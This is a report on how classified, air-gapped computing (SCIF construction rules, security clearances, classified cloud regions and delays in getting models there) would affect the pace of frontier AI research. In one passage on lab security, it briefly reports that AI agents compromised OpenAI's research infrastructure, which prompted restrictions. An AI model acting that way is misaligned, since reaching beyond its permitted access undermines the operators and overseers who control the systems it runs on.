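# Engineering Speed Inside Classified, Air-Gapped Computing Facilities

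## What private AI labs do quickly and what classified computing changes

Classified computing facilities are the offices, laboratories and data centers where the US government and its contractors handle information they must keep secret for national security. Many are air-gapped, which means their computers are not connected to the internet or any other outside network, and data enters or leaves only through controlled transfers. AI models already run in such facilities. Some people have proposed also developing frontier models (the most capable models of their day) there, either because the training data is secret or because a foreign state might steal the finished model.

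Private AI companies work under almost the opposite conditions from classified facilities. Their researchers constantly download other people's code, rent computers from any provider that has them available, and call in a supplier's engineers when something breaks. Whether a classified facility could match their speed depends on how the companies use that freedom.

### The iteration loop

Most AI research is a repeated cycle of changing something, running an experiment, reading the result, and deciding what to change next. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's 2026 account of how it uses its model Claude, describes most progress as incremental work of this kind. Ideas as large as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, come years apart.

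Suppose a researcher thinks that a different ordering of the training data would help. The researcher edits the code, now mostly by instructing a coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs code by itself. The new code often needs packages, which are bundles of software that other people maintain and give away. One command downloads these packages, and any others they depend on, from the internet in seconds. The researcher then launches a batch of small training runs, each with slightly different settings, on a shared cluster of AI chips, watches the results come in, and stops bad runs early.

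If the small runs look good, labs do larger ones, because an improvement in a small model can vanish in a big one. Anthropic has a team for this step, whose job is to reduce uncertainty before the company uses computing power on a large run, according to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*. Engineers then merge the change into the main training run, test the resulting model and release it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds steps such as writing evaluations, building test infrastructure and catching bugs during training, and notes that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop.

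The experiments need a lot of hardware of their own. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in two well-documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing each improvement took to develop. Among those that used significant resources, the requirement doubled every year. A facility with just enough chips for one big training run would therefore be short of capacity for the research that makes the run worthwhile. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

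### The pace in 2026

AI now writes most of the code at the labs that publish figures. Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026 to Claude, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google's figure for new code was 75% in April, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Anthropic's typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The share of code that AI writes also differs from the share of research it does. Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

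By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent computing a day. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI's supply of chips also grew over this period, so the increase cannot be attributed entirely to agents.

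At Anthropic, for example, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else, and Claude tried one setting after another until it found the debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

The effect of all this on a lab's speed is less certain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimates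 range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and that the figure is 1.4 times when the comparison includes models from other labs. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

Even at the low end of that range, the coding agent is now part of a lab's equipment. A team behind an air gap cannot use an agent that runs in a company's data center, so it needs a copy inside the facility, chips to run it on, and a way to replace it when a better one comes out.

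Release dates are easier to count, but the counts vary widely because they cover different things. R&D World reported in June 2026 that, by one tracker's count, the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases was 49 days so far that year, down from about 170 in 2023. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, pooled the flagship models of seven labs and counted 23 in the first half of 2026, with a median gap of 7 days. LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker*, which includes every minor variant, shows that OpenAI averaged a release every 4 days, Anthropic every 9 and Google every 10 over a 180-day window in 2026. Most of these releases are small improvements. Tunguz, an investor, used a composite score of model ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found about 3.5 months between large advances at the frontier, in data that begins in November 2025.

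A model that reaches a classified network five months late is about three releases behind its maker's latest, given 49 days between releases, but only one or two large steps behind the frontier, given 3.5 months between those steps.

### Levels, networks and permissions

Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, US officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to whether its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. The levels exist so that the effort spent protecting information matches the harm a leak would do. Some Top Secret intelligence is further restricted to named programs, and people may work on it only in a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a room or building with its own construction rules. A separate law, the Atomic Energy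 Act of 1954, governs nuclear weapons data. In every case, readers must have both a clearance and a need for the information in their job.

Each classification level has its own networks. On an unclassified network, an engineer can download code and let a vendor log in to fix a fault, but neither is possible on a classified one. A classified network can still be very large. SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for Secret data, connects bases around the world over encrypted lines. The air gap exists to remove any outside connection that a remote attacker or a careless or disloyal employee could use.

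Data still has to get in and out. A cross-domain transfer is the checked movement of files between networks of different classification, through a one-way device, a filtering gateway, or a hand-carried disk. The checks exist because a file can bring malware in or take secrets out. In 2008, an infected flash drive in a military laptop in the Middle East spread a worm onto classified US networks. AI researchers need to bring in packages, datasets and models. They send less data out, but it is often harder to transfer. An error log from a classified run may contain secrets, so an engineer cannot paste it into an email to the vendor.

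Impact levels are the Pentagon's grades for commercial cloud systems. They let many military customers rely on one security assessment of a provider. IL2 covers public information, IL4 and IL5 cover increasingly sensitive unclassified data, and IL6 covers data up to Secret. Top Secret systems fall outside the scale. An AI product that has reached IL5 is therefore approved only for unclassified data, though announcements can make it sound as if it handles secrets.

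An authorization to operate (ATO) is an official's formal acceptance of the security risk of running a given system on a given network. Its purpose is to make a named person responsible for that risk. To get one, a team typically documents its system, puts a list of security controls in place, has an assessor test them, and submits the results to the official, who may refuse or attach conditions. Unclassified government systems also need an ATO, but a private lab's own cluster does not. Comparing a classified project directly with a private one would therefore attribute to secrecy some delay that any government project would face.

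Tight security can also slow a lab that does no classified work. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service its training depended on, then restored it with heavy restrictions. (A container is a sealed bundle of software that runs the same way on any machine.) Computing for reinforcement learning, one kind of training, fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. OpenAI was also pausing some of that training by choice, so the restrictions don't explain the whole drop. A second round of restrictions provides clearer evidence. On August 7, the company confined its Astra model to higher-security research environments, and the following week the chips allotted to Astra-class work fell by a further 59.2%. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. A lab entirely behind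 an air gap would not have a less restricted cluster to move to.

### Four kinds of work that "AI on a classified network" can mean

Running a finished model is the least demanding task. The facility needs the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training, along with software and chips to run the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once everything is installed, nothing more has to cross the air gap until the next version. The maker of a closed model must agree to hand over the weights or install them itself. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the research group Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models in quality by an average of four months.

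Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, such as intelligence reports with the correct summaries. It needs everything above, plus training software and access to weights that the team can change, though a modest cluster is usually enough. The examples may already be inside the facility, which is often the reason for doing the work there.

Large-scale reinforcement learning needs much more outside material. The model attempts tasks millions of times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The tasks come in environments, such as a code repository with tests, a simulated office computer, or a set of problems with known answers. Many environments run in containers full of public software, and some require live internet access. Once a model has mastered an environment, it learns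 little more from it, so the lab needs a steady supply of new ones.

Pretraining from scratch teaches a new model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection. It takes the most chips and electricity in a single run, but the data is easy to move. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion fragments, which at roughly four bytes each is 60 terabytes, or a few hard drives. Images and video would add far more. Once started, the run needs little from outside except spare parts and people who can fix it. The research beforehand needs more from outside because it consists of thousands of turns of the iteration loop.

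When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99% of the computing used to train a model. Newer training methods now use a significant share and add much of the capability, according to a piece Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind staff. A classified facility that could pretrain a model but not supply what reinforcement learning needs would fall short of the current frontier.

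### Set-up time, model lag and loop time

"Slow" can refer to three different delays: set-up time, model lag and loop time. Set-up time runs from the decision to do work in a facility to the first run there, and includes construction, hardware, clearances and the ATO. Private labs also wait for buildings, power and chips, so only the extra wait is due to classification. Model lag is the time between a model's public release and its availability to users on a classified network. Loop time runs from a researcher's idea to a result. The labs publish proxies for loop time, such as experiments per researcher, but not loop time itself.

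Model lag matters most to an analyst who wants a good assistant, while loop time matters most to anyone trying to build a better model. A project could do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a laboratory might spend three years getting a machine approved and then run experiments on it as quickly as any company.

A fixed delay slows a fast lab proportionally more than a slow one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a turn of the loop takes ten hours and one turn in ten must wait a day for a file from outside. The average rises to 12.4 hours, an increase of 24%. If AI agents cut the work to three hours and the wait stays the same, the average rises from 3 hours to 5.4, an increase of 80%. Researchers can reduce the effect by working on something else during the wait, or by importing in advance whatever they expect to need. Anthropic has met the same effect on an open network,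 where human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of it.

Classification may lengthen any of these three times in an AI project. Its effect on each is the extra time the work takes compared with what the same organization would need on an open network.

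## Secure rooms and cleared staff: the SCIF standard

A classified AI project cannot start until it has a room and people who may enter it. If the work involves sensitive compartmented information (SCI), the restricted intelligence that SCIFs exist to protect, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) sets the rules for the room. This directive, usually called ICD 705, comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. An official who answers to an intelligence agency must accredit each SCIF before anyone uses it for SCI, so a company that builds and pays for a SCIF cannot approve it.

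Many classified projects can use a simpler room than a SCIF. Pentagon contractors do most of their ordinary classified work in open storage areas, which have reinforced walls, heavy doors and alarms but less protection against electronic eavesdropping. *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026) puts the number of private-sector secure areas of all kinds at over ten thousand. The delays described below apply to the stricter end of classified work.

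### What the rules require

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the details. A SCIF is a continuous shell. The suggested basic wall runs from the true floor to the true ceiling, so nobody can climb or listen through the space above the ceiling tiles. It has three layers of wallboard on studs, with sound-deadening fill and sealant at the top and bottom. Loud speech inside may be faintly audible outside, but a listener must not be able to understand it. Rooms with loudspeakers or video conferencing must meet a higher standard.

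The alarm rules depend on how staff store classified material. In closed storage, staff lock everything in approved safes when they leave, and guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes. In open storage, material can stay out on desks and shelves, and guards must respond within five minutes, or 15 if the SCIF has an outer layer of security, such as a fenced compound with controlled gates. Someone with SCI access must also inspect the room, normally within an hour.

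Computers leak faint radio and electrical signals that an eavesdropper can sometimes turn back into data. The protections against this are called TEMPEST. A government-certified specialist reviews the building plans and decides whether the walls need foil or other shielding. The decision depends partly on how much the signals weaken before they reach the edge of the area the site controls.

Every pipe, cable and duct through the shell is a possible way in or out, so builders must keep them to a minimum. Electricity should enter at a single point. Ducts with openings larger than 96 square inches, about the size of a dinner plate, generally need steel bars or a grille, and an inspection hatch. Wireless equipment needs special approval.

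Accreditation starts before construction, when the accrediting official reviews the design concept, the final design and a plan for keeping the construction site secure. The room is inspected when it is finished and at least every five years after that. The official can accept an unusual design if it protects the room as well as the standard one would.

### Time, cost and the changes of 2025 and 2026

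Planning, building and accrediting a SCIF takes 12 to 24 months or longer in most cases, according to *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), by the real-estate company Cushman & Wakefield. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), from the law firm Holland & Knight, gives a longer estimate of 12 to 18 months for accreditation alone and warns of delays for vault doors, special seals and foil barriers. Both are unaudited estimates from firms that advise on such projects. Fisher, who manages facility security at Honeywell Aerospace, says only that a compliant space costs several times as much as a traditional office.

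Some of the expense may come from how agencies apply the rules. Spangler and Adler argue in *Imperatives for Meeting Risk Management and Efficiencies Goals for Industry Classified Facilities* that ICD 705 was meant to let officials match protection to the threat at each site. In practice, they say, officials work through a checklist and require expensive features without asking whether an adversary could exploit their absence. Both have long experience in government security, but they don't support their account with measurements.

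The rules have also become less predictable. In January 2025, the Director of National Intelligence ordered all US SCIFs to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. Before the order, older rooms could operate under the rules in force when they were last accredited. Companies spent much of 2025 deciding which rooms were worth upgrading. Stolley and colleagues described the change as a new standard that would require rebuilding many, perhaps most, existing SCIFs. Then, on May 4, 2026, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdrew the compliance plans that the 2028 timetable depended on. Cushman & Wakefield reports that the 2021 specifications remain in force, but that a revision is coming and may apply to rooms that are already accredited. SCIF designers now have to guess what that revision will require.

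Borrowing an existing SCIF avoids most of this wait. Under ICD 705, any SCIF accredited without a waiver must be available to other intelligence agencies. The borrower still has to file a form for coordinators on both sides to approve, and needs a separate security review to bring in its own computers. Spangler and Adler say agencies treat contractors' SCIFs as their own property and distrust each other's requests, which adds delay and cost. INSA, an association of intelligence contractors and agencies, has recommended "We-Work" style SCIFs that several organizations could share. A shared SCIF could give researchers desks, but a large AI cluster would still need its own building.

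Not all of the 12 to 24 months is extra time, since a private company also has to fit out an office. A large data center takes long enough to build that its owner can do much of the accreditation work during construction. The delay matters most when a lab already has the chips and wants to move them into a secure building that has not been built yet.

### Applying office rules to a data center

Most of the specifications seem written for offices and conference rooms. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting frontier labs, suggests that these labs may need an updated ICD 705 with additional rules for AI data centers.

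Cooling a large data center with outside air would require large openings, all with bars and inspection hatches. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. If the air warmed by 15°C on its way through, a 100-megawatt data center would need about 5,500 cubic meters of it a second. Even at a brisk five meters a second, that much air would need more than 1,000 square meters of openings. Water carries far more heat than the same volume of air. With a 10°C rise, the same data center would need about 2.4 cubic meters of water a second, which fits through pipes with a total cross-section of roughly one square meter in each direction. Liquid cooling, which many new AI chips need anyway, therefore removes most of the problem, although the specialist may require electrical breaks in metal pipes.

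Power is harder to reconcile with the rules. Large data centers usually bring in electricity by several separate routes so that one fault cannot stop everything, but the specifications recommend a single entry point. Because the single entry point is a recommendation, an accrediting official could approve another layout, though the owner would have to negotiate it.

Alarms also become more work as the building grows. To check the motion sensors, a tester walks four steps, pauses, walks four more, and repeats this throughout the SCIF from different directions. The owner must test the alarm system twice a year and investigate any section that produces more than one false alarm in 30 days. Alarms are mandatory only when a SCIF is unoccupied, so staffing the building around the clock would reduce the dependence on them.

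AI companies often add new halls to a site while the old ones are running. Inside a SCIF, barriers must separate builders from classified work, and cleared staff must escort any uncleared workers. Accrediting each hall separately would keep most of the construction outside the secure area, but would mean repeating the paperwork for each one.

A large site makes some SCIF rules easier to meet. Its fences and gates can qualify it for the 15-minute alarm response, and distance from the public road weakens stray signals, which may reduce the shielding it needs. A server hall can also have less soundproofing if nobody holds classified conversations there.

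### A working day inside

Staff leave their phones outside. The specifications classify smartphones as high-risk devices, and officials may approve only government-owned or contractor-owned ones, for official business and with safeguards. Nobody may use a personal laptop for SCI. Some medical devices are allowed after a technical review.

Because SCI may not leave a SCIF, researchers cannot work on it from home. At a private lab, an engineer whose training run crashes at 3 a.m. can often restart it from home. At a secure site, the run waits until the engineer drives in, unless someone on the night shift can fix it. The delay might last an hour or the rest of the night. A lab can avoid much of this delay by paying for night shifts and running AI agents inside the facility to handle common faults.

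Visits from suppliers take more preparation. An uncleared technician needs an escort at all times, and a light or sign must warn everyone else to hide their screens and stop discussing classified information. The site's security officer decides how many escorts each group needs. Any diagnostic computer the technician uses must stay under the SCIF's control, with procedures to stop it from picking up classified data. Cloud providers avoid some of these steps by employing their own cleared support staff.

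Large clusters break often enough that a site relying on escorted technicians would gradually build up a queue of machines awaiting repair. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about eight a day, and most came from hardware. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster four times as large would have about 31 a day. Automated systems handled nearly all of Meta's interruptions without significant help from people, and the same software would work behind an air gap, but technicians would still have to repair the faulty machines.

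Failed parts are also a problem because they may contain secrets. For office equipment such as copiers, the specifications require staff to erase any memory that loses its contents without power, then remove disks and other permanent storage for destruction. If a site treats its servers the same way, it cannot return a failed drive to the maker for replacement or diagnosis. Server makers sell contracts that let customers keep failed drives, so for drives the drawback is mostly the added expense. AI chips are harder to handle. Their main memory loses its contents without power, but their circuit boards also carry small permanent memory chips, and a board may be useless to the maker once those are removed. A secure site would need a large stock of spares, and the supplier would learn less about why its newest chips were failing.

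These restrictions add more to loop time for some work than for other work. They may not slow a researcher launching a small experiment on a working cluster, but they could delay a team debugging a new type of chip by days, because that team would normally have the maker's engineers in the room or on a call.

### Getting a clearance

An employer that needs classified access has to sponsor a person's clearance application. The applicant fills in a long form covering past addresses, jobs, finances and foreign contacts. Investigators check records and conduct interviews, and an official then decides whether to trust the applicant, a step called adjudication. SCI access requires a further approval and a briefing, and some agencies also require a polygraph test.

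Contractors waited an average of 243 days for an initial Top Secret clearance in the third quarter of fiscal 2026 (April to June), according to Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency figures reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site. Starting the case took 20 days, the investigation 97 and adjudication 126. A Secret clearance took 197 days, including 117 for adjudication. Adjudication was the longest stage for both clearances, so adding investigators would not be enough to solve the problem.

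Other official figures are lower because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. On that basis, ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reports 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret among contractors in the first quarter. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), which covers the whole executive branch, reports that from January to March the category that includes Top Secret took 148 days and the one that includes Secret took 85. The council's goals are 75 and 40 days. Its Top Secret figure was 220 days two quarters earlier, but a rising backlog of investigations could reverse this improvement.

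These numbers are approximate. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has found the government's data on clearance times too unreliable for proper oversight. In a review of the government's new vetting software, GAO also noted that agencies missed their goals for nearly every phase of the clearance process.

A private lab has no equivalent wait, although it may run background checks or wait for a visa. A leading lab's frontier releases come a median of 49 days apart, so about five would fit into the 243-day wait for clearance. A researcher would therefore begin classified work on a rather different generation of models from the one available when they applied.

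### Who cannot get one

Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, generally restricts clearances to US citizens, so permanent residents do not qualify. An agency can grant a foreign national with special expertise limited access for a particular project, but only up to Secret and only to information that the United States could release to that person's country. The SCIF specifications also provide for officers from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand under agreements between governments. A British researcher working for an American AI company would not normally qualify under those agreements.

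This matters more for AI than for most defense work because so many AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. Many have become citizens and are eligible for clearances, though adjudicators consider foreign relatives, property and other ties, which can prolong or end a case. The SL5 draft from Thiergart and colleagues would use private vetting tiers in place of government clearances, but these tiers would not give anyone access to classified data.

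### A 300-person research team

Suppose a private lab wants to move a 300-person team onto a project that requires SCI. The following assumptions are mostly invented, but they make the arithmetic visible:

- 40% of the team, or 120 people, are ineligible because they are not US citizens.
- Of the other 180, 15 already have a current clearance and SCI access that transfer within days.
- The remaining 165 all apply on the first day, and everyone eventually succeeds.
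- Their clearances take an average of 243 days, the contractor figure for Top Secret, and SCI approval adds no time.
- A SCIF is ready, and the company already has permission to do classified work.

If every case took exactly the average time, the team could have 15 people from month one through month six and 180 by month twelve. But cases vary, and if a quarter of the applicants finished within six months and 85% within a year, which is compatible with the same average, the team would grow to 56 by month six and 155 by month twelve.

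| Case | Month 1 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCI work, every case takes 243 days | 15 | 15 | 180 |
| SCI work, times vary around that average | 15 | 56 | 155 |
| Lower-level work on interim clearances | 147 | 147 | 180 |

The last row assumes that 80% of the applicants, or 132 people, receive an interim clearance in the first month and that the project can use them on work below SCI.

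The ineligible share matters more in the long run than the waiting time. If 40% are ineligible, the team can never include more than 180 of its original members. That limit would be 240 if the share were 20%, and 120 if it were 60%. The lab would have to replace the ineligible members with citizens, who may already be working for a competitor.

Clearance times also affect an established team. If 20% of the 180 left each year and their replacements all needed new clearances, the lab would hire 36 people a year and have about 24 waiting for clearance at any moment. A private lab could put the same recruits to work in their first week.

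### Ways to reduce the wait

The government already lets about 80% of the people it vets begin work on a preliminary decision, before the full investigation ends, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). In the category that includes Top Secret, such decisions took about 24 days in the third quarter. The table's interim case uses both figures and is probably too optimistic, because the 80% covers federal jobs of every kind, only about half of agencies supplied data, and permission to start a job is not the same as access to classified information. An interim Top Secret clearance does not by itself give access to SCI, since the agency that controls the information has to agree. Interim clearances would therefore help a project at the Secret level much more than one inside a SCIF.

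Hiring people who already have clearances is faster still. Transferring a clearance within the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) takes about two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council. If 60 of the 300 researchers had current SCI access instead of 15, the project could start with four times as many people. Former staff of intelligence agencies and national laboratories are the obvious recruits, and a lab could also get some of its own researchers cleared long before it needed them. It is hard to find people who have both a clearance and recent experience training frontier models.

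The best option may be to keep most of the team outside the secure facility. A lab could write its training code on an open network, test it on public data and carry it inside only when it worked. The 120 people without access to secrets could then contribute from the first day, as could anyone awaiting a clearance. A smaller team inside would run the code on the classified data.

How much work can happen outside the facility depends on what is secret. If only the training data is secret, most of the research can happen outside. But when a run goes wrong, colleagues outside cannot look at classified outputs, so the inside team has to reproduce the fault on public data or describe it without revealing anything classified. If the model's weights are secret, everyone who evaluates, fine-tunes or examines the model needs access too. If the training methods are secret, as they might be in a project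 meant to keep a lead over another country, very little of the useful work can stay outside.

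## Classified cloud regions and the first GPT-4 in a Top Secret cloud

Once a project has an accredited room and staff with security clearances, it needs computers approved for secret data. It can buy and install its own or rent them in a classified cloud region, a set of data centers that a commercial provider builds as a separate copy of its public cloud.

Renting saves the most time at the start. In June 2026, Amazon opened its Secret region to defense contractors, most of which had previously built their own classified systems. Amazon says the service can set up a new classified environment in days instead of months. Its first customer, Northrop Grumman, would have needed months just to buy the hardware for its first project there. These figures come from Amazon, which sells the service, and don't include some of the wait. A contractor must still get government approval and run a private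 line from its own secure facility to the region. Agencies also need time to buy the service. CIA Director John Ratcliffe has said that the agency cut its acquisition times from 12–24 months to under six, GovConWire reports.

### How a separate cloud works

When an engineer rents a server in a public cloud, one system checks the engineer's identity, another finds a free machine, and a third starts recording the charges. Many of these systems rely on others elsewhere in the provider's worldwide network. An air-gapped region cannot reach that network, so the provider has to install a complete working set of these systems inside the region.

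Providers publish little about how they do this for secret data. Amazon has described an unclassified example, a separate copy of its cloud for European customers with its own identity, billing and metering systems. Amazon's US government regions are physically and logically separate from its commercial cloud, according to heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*. Customers reach the Secret region over dedicated lines.

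Updating a classified region is harder than updating the public cloud, where engineers can release new code many times a day and servers fetch it automatically. The provider has to carry each release across the air gap, and staff inside have to install and test it there. Those staff need clearances, and a Top Secret clearance takes about eight months for a new contractor.

The provider also needs the government's approval. Amazon Web Services (AWS) designed its Secret region to meet the Pentagon's IL6 requirements and Intelligence Community Directive 503, which sets the intelligence agencies' rules for accepting a computer system's security risk.

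### From one CIA contract to four providers

The first classified region grew out of a contract worth up to $600 million that the CIA signed with AWS in 2013. AWS had opened GovCloud, a region for sensitive but unclassified government data, in 2011. It opened its first Top Secret region in 2014, which Amazon describes as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. ITPro's *AWS stores US spy agency data in Secret Region* describes the Top Secret region as reportedly offline and separate from the rest of AWS. AWS added a Secret region in 2017, which agencies outside the intelligence community could use if they had their own contract and access to a Secret network.

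Amazon's competitors arrived years later. Microsoft opened its Top Secret regions in 2021, Oracle won accreditation for Top Secret work in 2023, and Google won it in 2024 for an air-gapped version of its cloud. By then the government was deliberately dividing its business among several companies. The CIA chose five companies for its next cloud contract in 2020, including Amazon and these three competitors, and the Pentagon chose the same four for its own in 2022.

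AWS has since added a second region at each level. AWS says that Top Secret-West, which opened in 2021, lets customers keep running if the eastern region fails. Secret-West launched on October 22, 2025, eight years after the first Secret region (AWS, 2025). Opening the Secret region to contractors also took years, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026). Dave Levy, who runs AWS's public-sector business, thanked two Pentagon agencies for their help with that effort.

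### How late chips and services arrive

AWS provides the clearest measure of how much later hardware reaches classified regions, because it dates its announcements. Servers with the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, reached the public cloud on July 26, 2023 (AWS, 2023). AWS announced the same servers for its Secret region 386 days later, on August 15, 2024 (AWS, 2024). The smaller L4 chip reached that region in February 2025 (AWS, 2025).

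Software can take longer than chips to reach classified regions. SageMaker, AWS's toolkit for building and training models, reached the Secret region almost six years after its public launch (AWS, *Introducing Amazon SageMaker*, 2023). Bedrock, the service through which AWS customers use finished models, reached the Top Secret cloud on January 13, 2025 (AWS News Feed, 2025) and the Secret region ten months later (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock is now available*, 2025).

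| Chip or service | Public launch | Government region | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A10G servers | November 2021 | Secret, October 2023 | 23 |
| H100 servers | July 2023 | Secret, August 2024 | 13 |
| L4 servers | April 2024 | Secret, February 2025 | 11 |
| SageMaker | November 2017 | Secret, October 2023 | 71 |
| Bedrock | September 2023 | Top Secret, January 2025 | 16 |
| Bedrock | September 2023 | Secret, November 2025 | 26 |
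| Blackwell B200 servers | May 2025 | GovCloud (unclassified), May 2026 | 12 |

The last row suggests that classification is not the main cause of the hardware delay. GovCloud has no air gap and holds no classified data, yet servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips took about a year to get there (AWS, 2026), close to the H100's delay in the Secret region. The comparison is rough because the chips are from different generations, but one likely explanation for both delays is that AWS sends scarce new chips first to the regions where most of its customers are.

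Whatever the cause, a year's delay puts a team that trains models at a disadvantage. AWS says the Blackwell servers offer up to twice the performance of their predecessors, so a team still waiting for them might need twice as many machines for the same experiment.

The number of chips also matters. On the public cloud, AWS offered H100s in clusters of up to 20,000, but its announcement for the Secret region gave no cluster size. When AWS brought SageMaker to that region in 2023, it described training jobs that could scale to "tens of instances" (servers). Fifty servers with eight chips each would have 400 chips, enough to fine-tune many models but about a fortieth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.

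### Why services arrive late

A cloud service is usually built to rely on internet access. It may download packages when it starts, check a security certificate with an outside company, send error reports to its developers, or call another of the provider's services that isn't yet available in the classified region. Before moving the service, engineers have to find each of these calls and either remove it or replace it with one that works inside the region. One missed call can stop the service from starting. A service that depends on several others also has to wait until the last of them is ready.

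Most of this work only has to be done once. If engineers design a service to run without outside calls from the beginning, later versions need much less repackaging. The provider still has to decide that enough classified customers want the service to justify the effort. That may explain why SageMaker took so much longer than Bedrock, although AWS has not given its reasons.

Each service then needs approval. AWS keeps a separate list of services the Pentagon has authorized at IL6, and a service available on the public cloud may not be on it. An agency that builds on an authorized service still needs an ATO for its own system.

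Models can need separate approval even when the service that runs them already has it. Several OpenAI and Nvidia models in GovCloud received IL4 and IL5 approval on June 25, 2026, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). OpenAI had published the first open weights for one of these families, GPT OSS, more than ten months earlier, so AWS could have copied the files at any time after that. The wait came from integration, approval and AWS's own priorities, and it was for use with unclassified data only.

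### GPT-4 in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud

Microsoft said its deployment of GPT-4 was the first time a major language model had run fully separated from the internet. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reported that the company had spent 18 months on the system, including overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, said the team was not sure how to build it when they began in 2022.

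The system went live on May 2, 2024, on a network that only the US government could reach. It could answer questions and write code, and about 10,000 people could in theory use it. Microsoft had finished its part of the work, but the intelligence agencies had not yet tested or accredited the system.

OpenAI had released GPT-4 to the public on March 14, 2023, so the model lag was 415 days, or nearly 14 months. This is a minimum, because analysts could not rely on the system for real work until the agencies accredited it. The 18 months of work were set-up time, which began around November 2022, about four months before the public release. Much of that time went into building the first system of its kind, so a second model would not need all of it.

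Chappell described the model as static, meaning it could read files but not learn from them. The government did not want the model to learn a secret from one user and reveal it to another. The public version of GPT-4 did not change its weights while answering questions either. Companies improve their models by training new versions, sometimes on records of how people used the old ones.

The company that makes an air-gapped model gets no records of how people use it. In AWS's Top Secret cloud, for example, AWS doesn't keep what customers type into Bedrock or share it with the companies whose models they use. If a model keeps misreading a certain type of intelligence report, the company that trained it will find out only if someone with a clearance writes an unclassified description of the problem. The model can still use new classified information without further training, because software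 can look up relevant documents and include them with each question. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes how this also lets an agency limit each analyst to the documents they are cleared to see.

OpenAI released GPT-4o, the successor to GPT-4, 11 days after Microsoft's system went live. Microsoft had approval to offer GPT-4o for Top Secret work by January 2025, about eight months later.

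### Model lag since 2024

The lag has fallen a good deal since then, at least for models with known dates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached AWS's Top Secret cloud 207 days after Anthropic first released it. Anthropic released an upgraded version under the same name in October 2024, and if AWS installed that one, the lag was 83 days.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the shortest gap on record between a model's public version and its arrival in AWS's classified regions. The model identifier in Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)* dates the public version to September 29, 2025. AWS offered a government version in its Secret region on November 22, 54 days later.

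| Model | Where it arrived | Model lag in days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Microsoft, Top Secret | 415 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AWS, Top Secret | 207 (or 83) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, government version | AWS, Secret | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | AWS GovCloud, unclassified | 34 to 64 |

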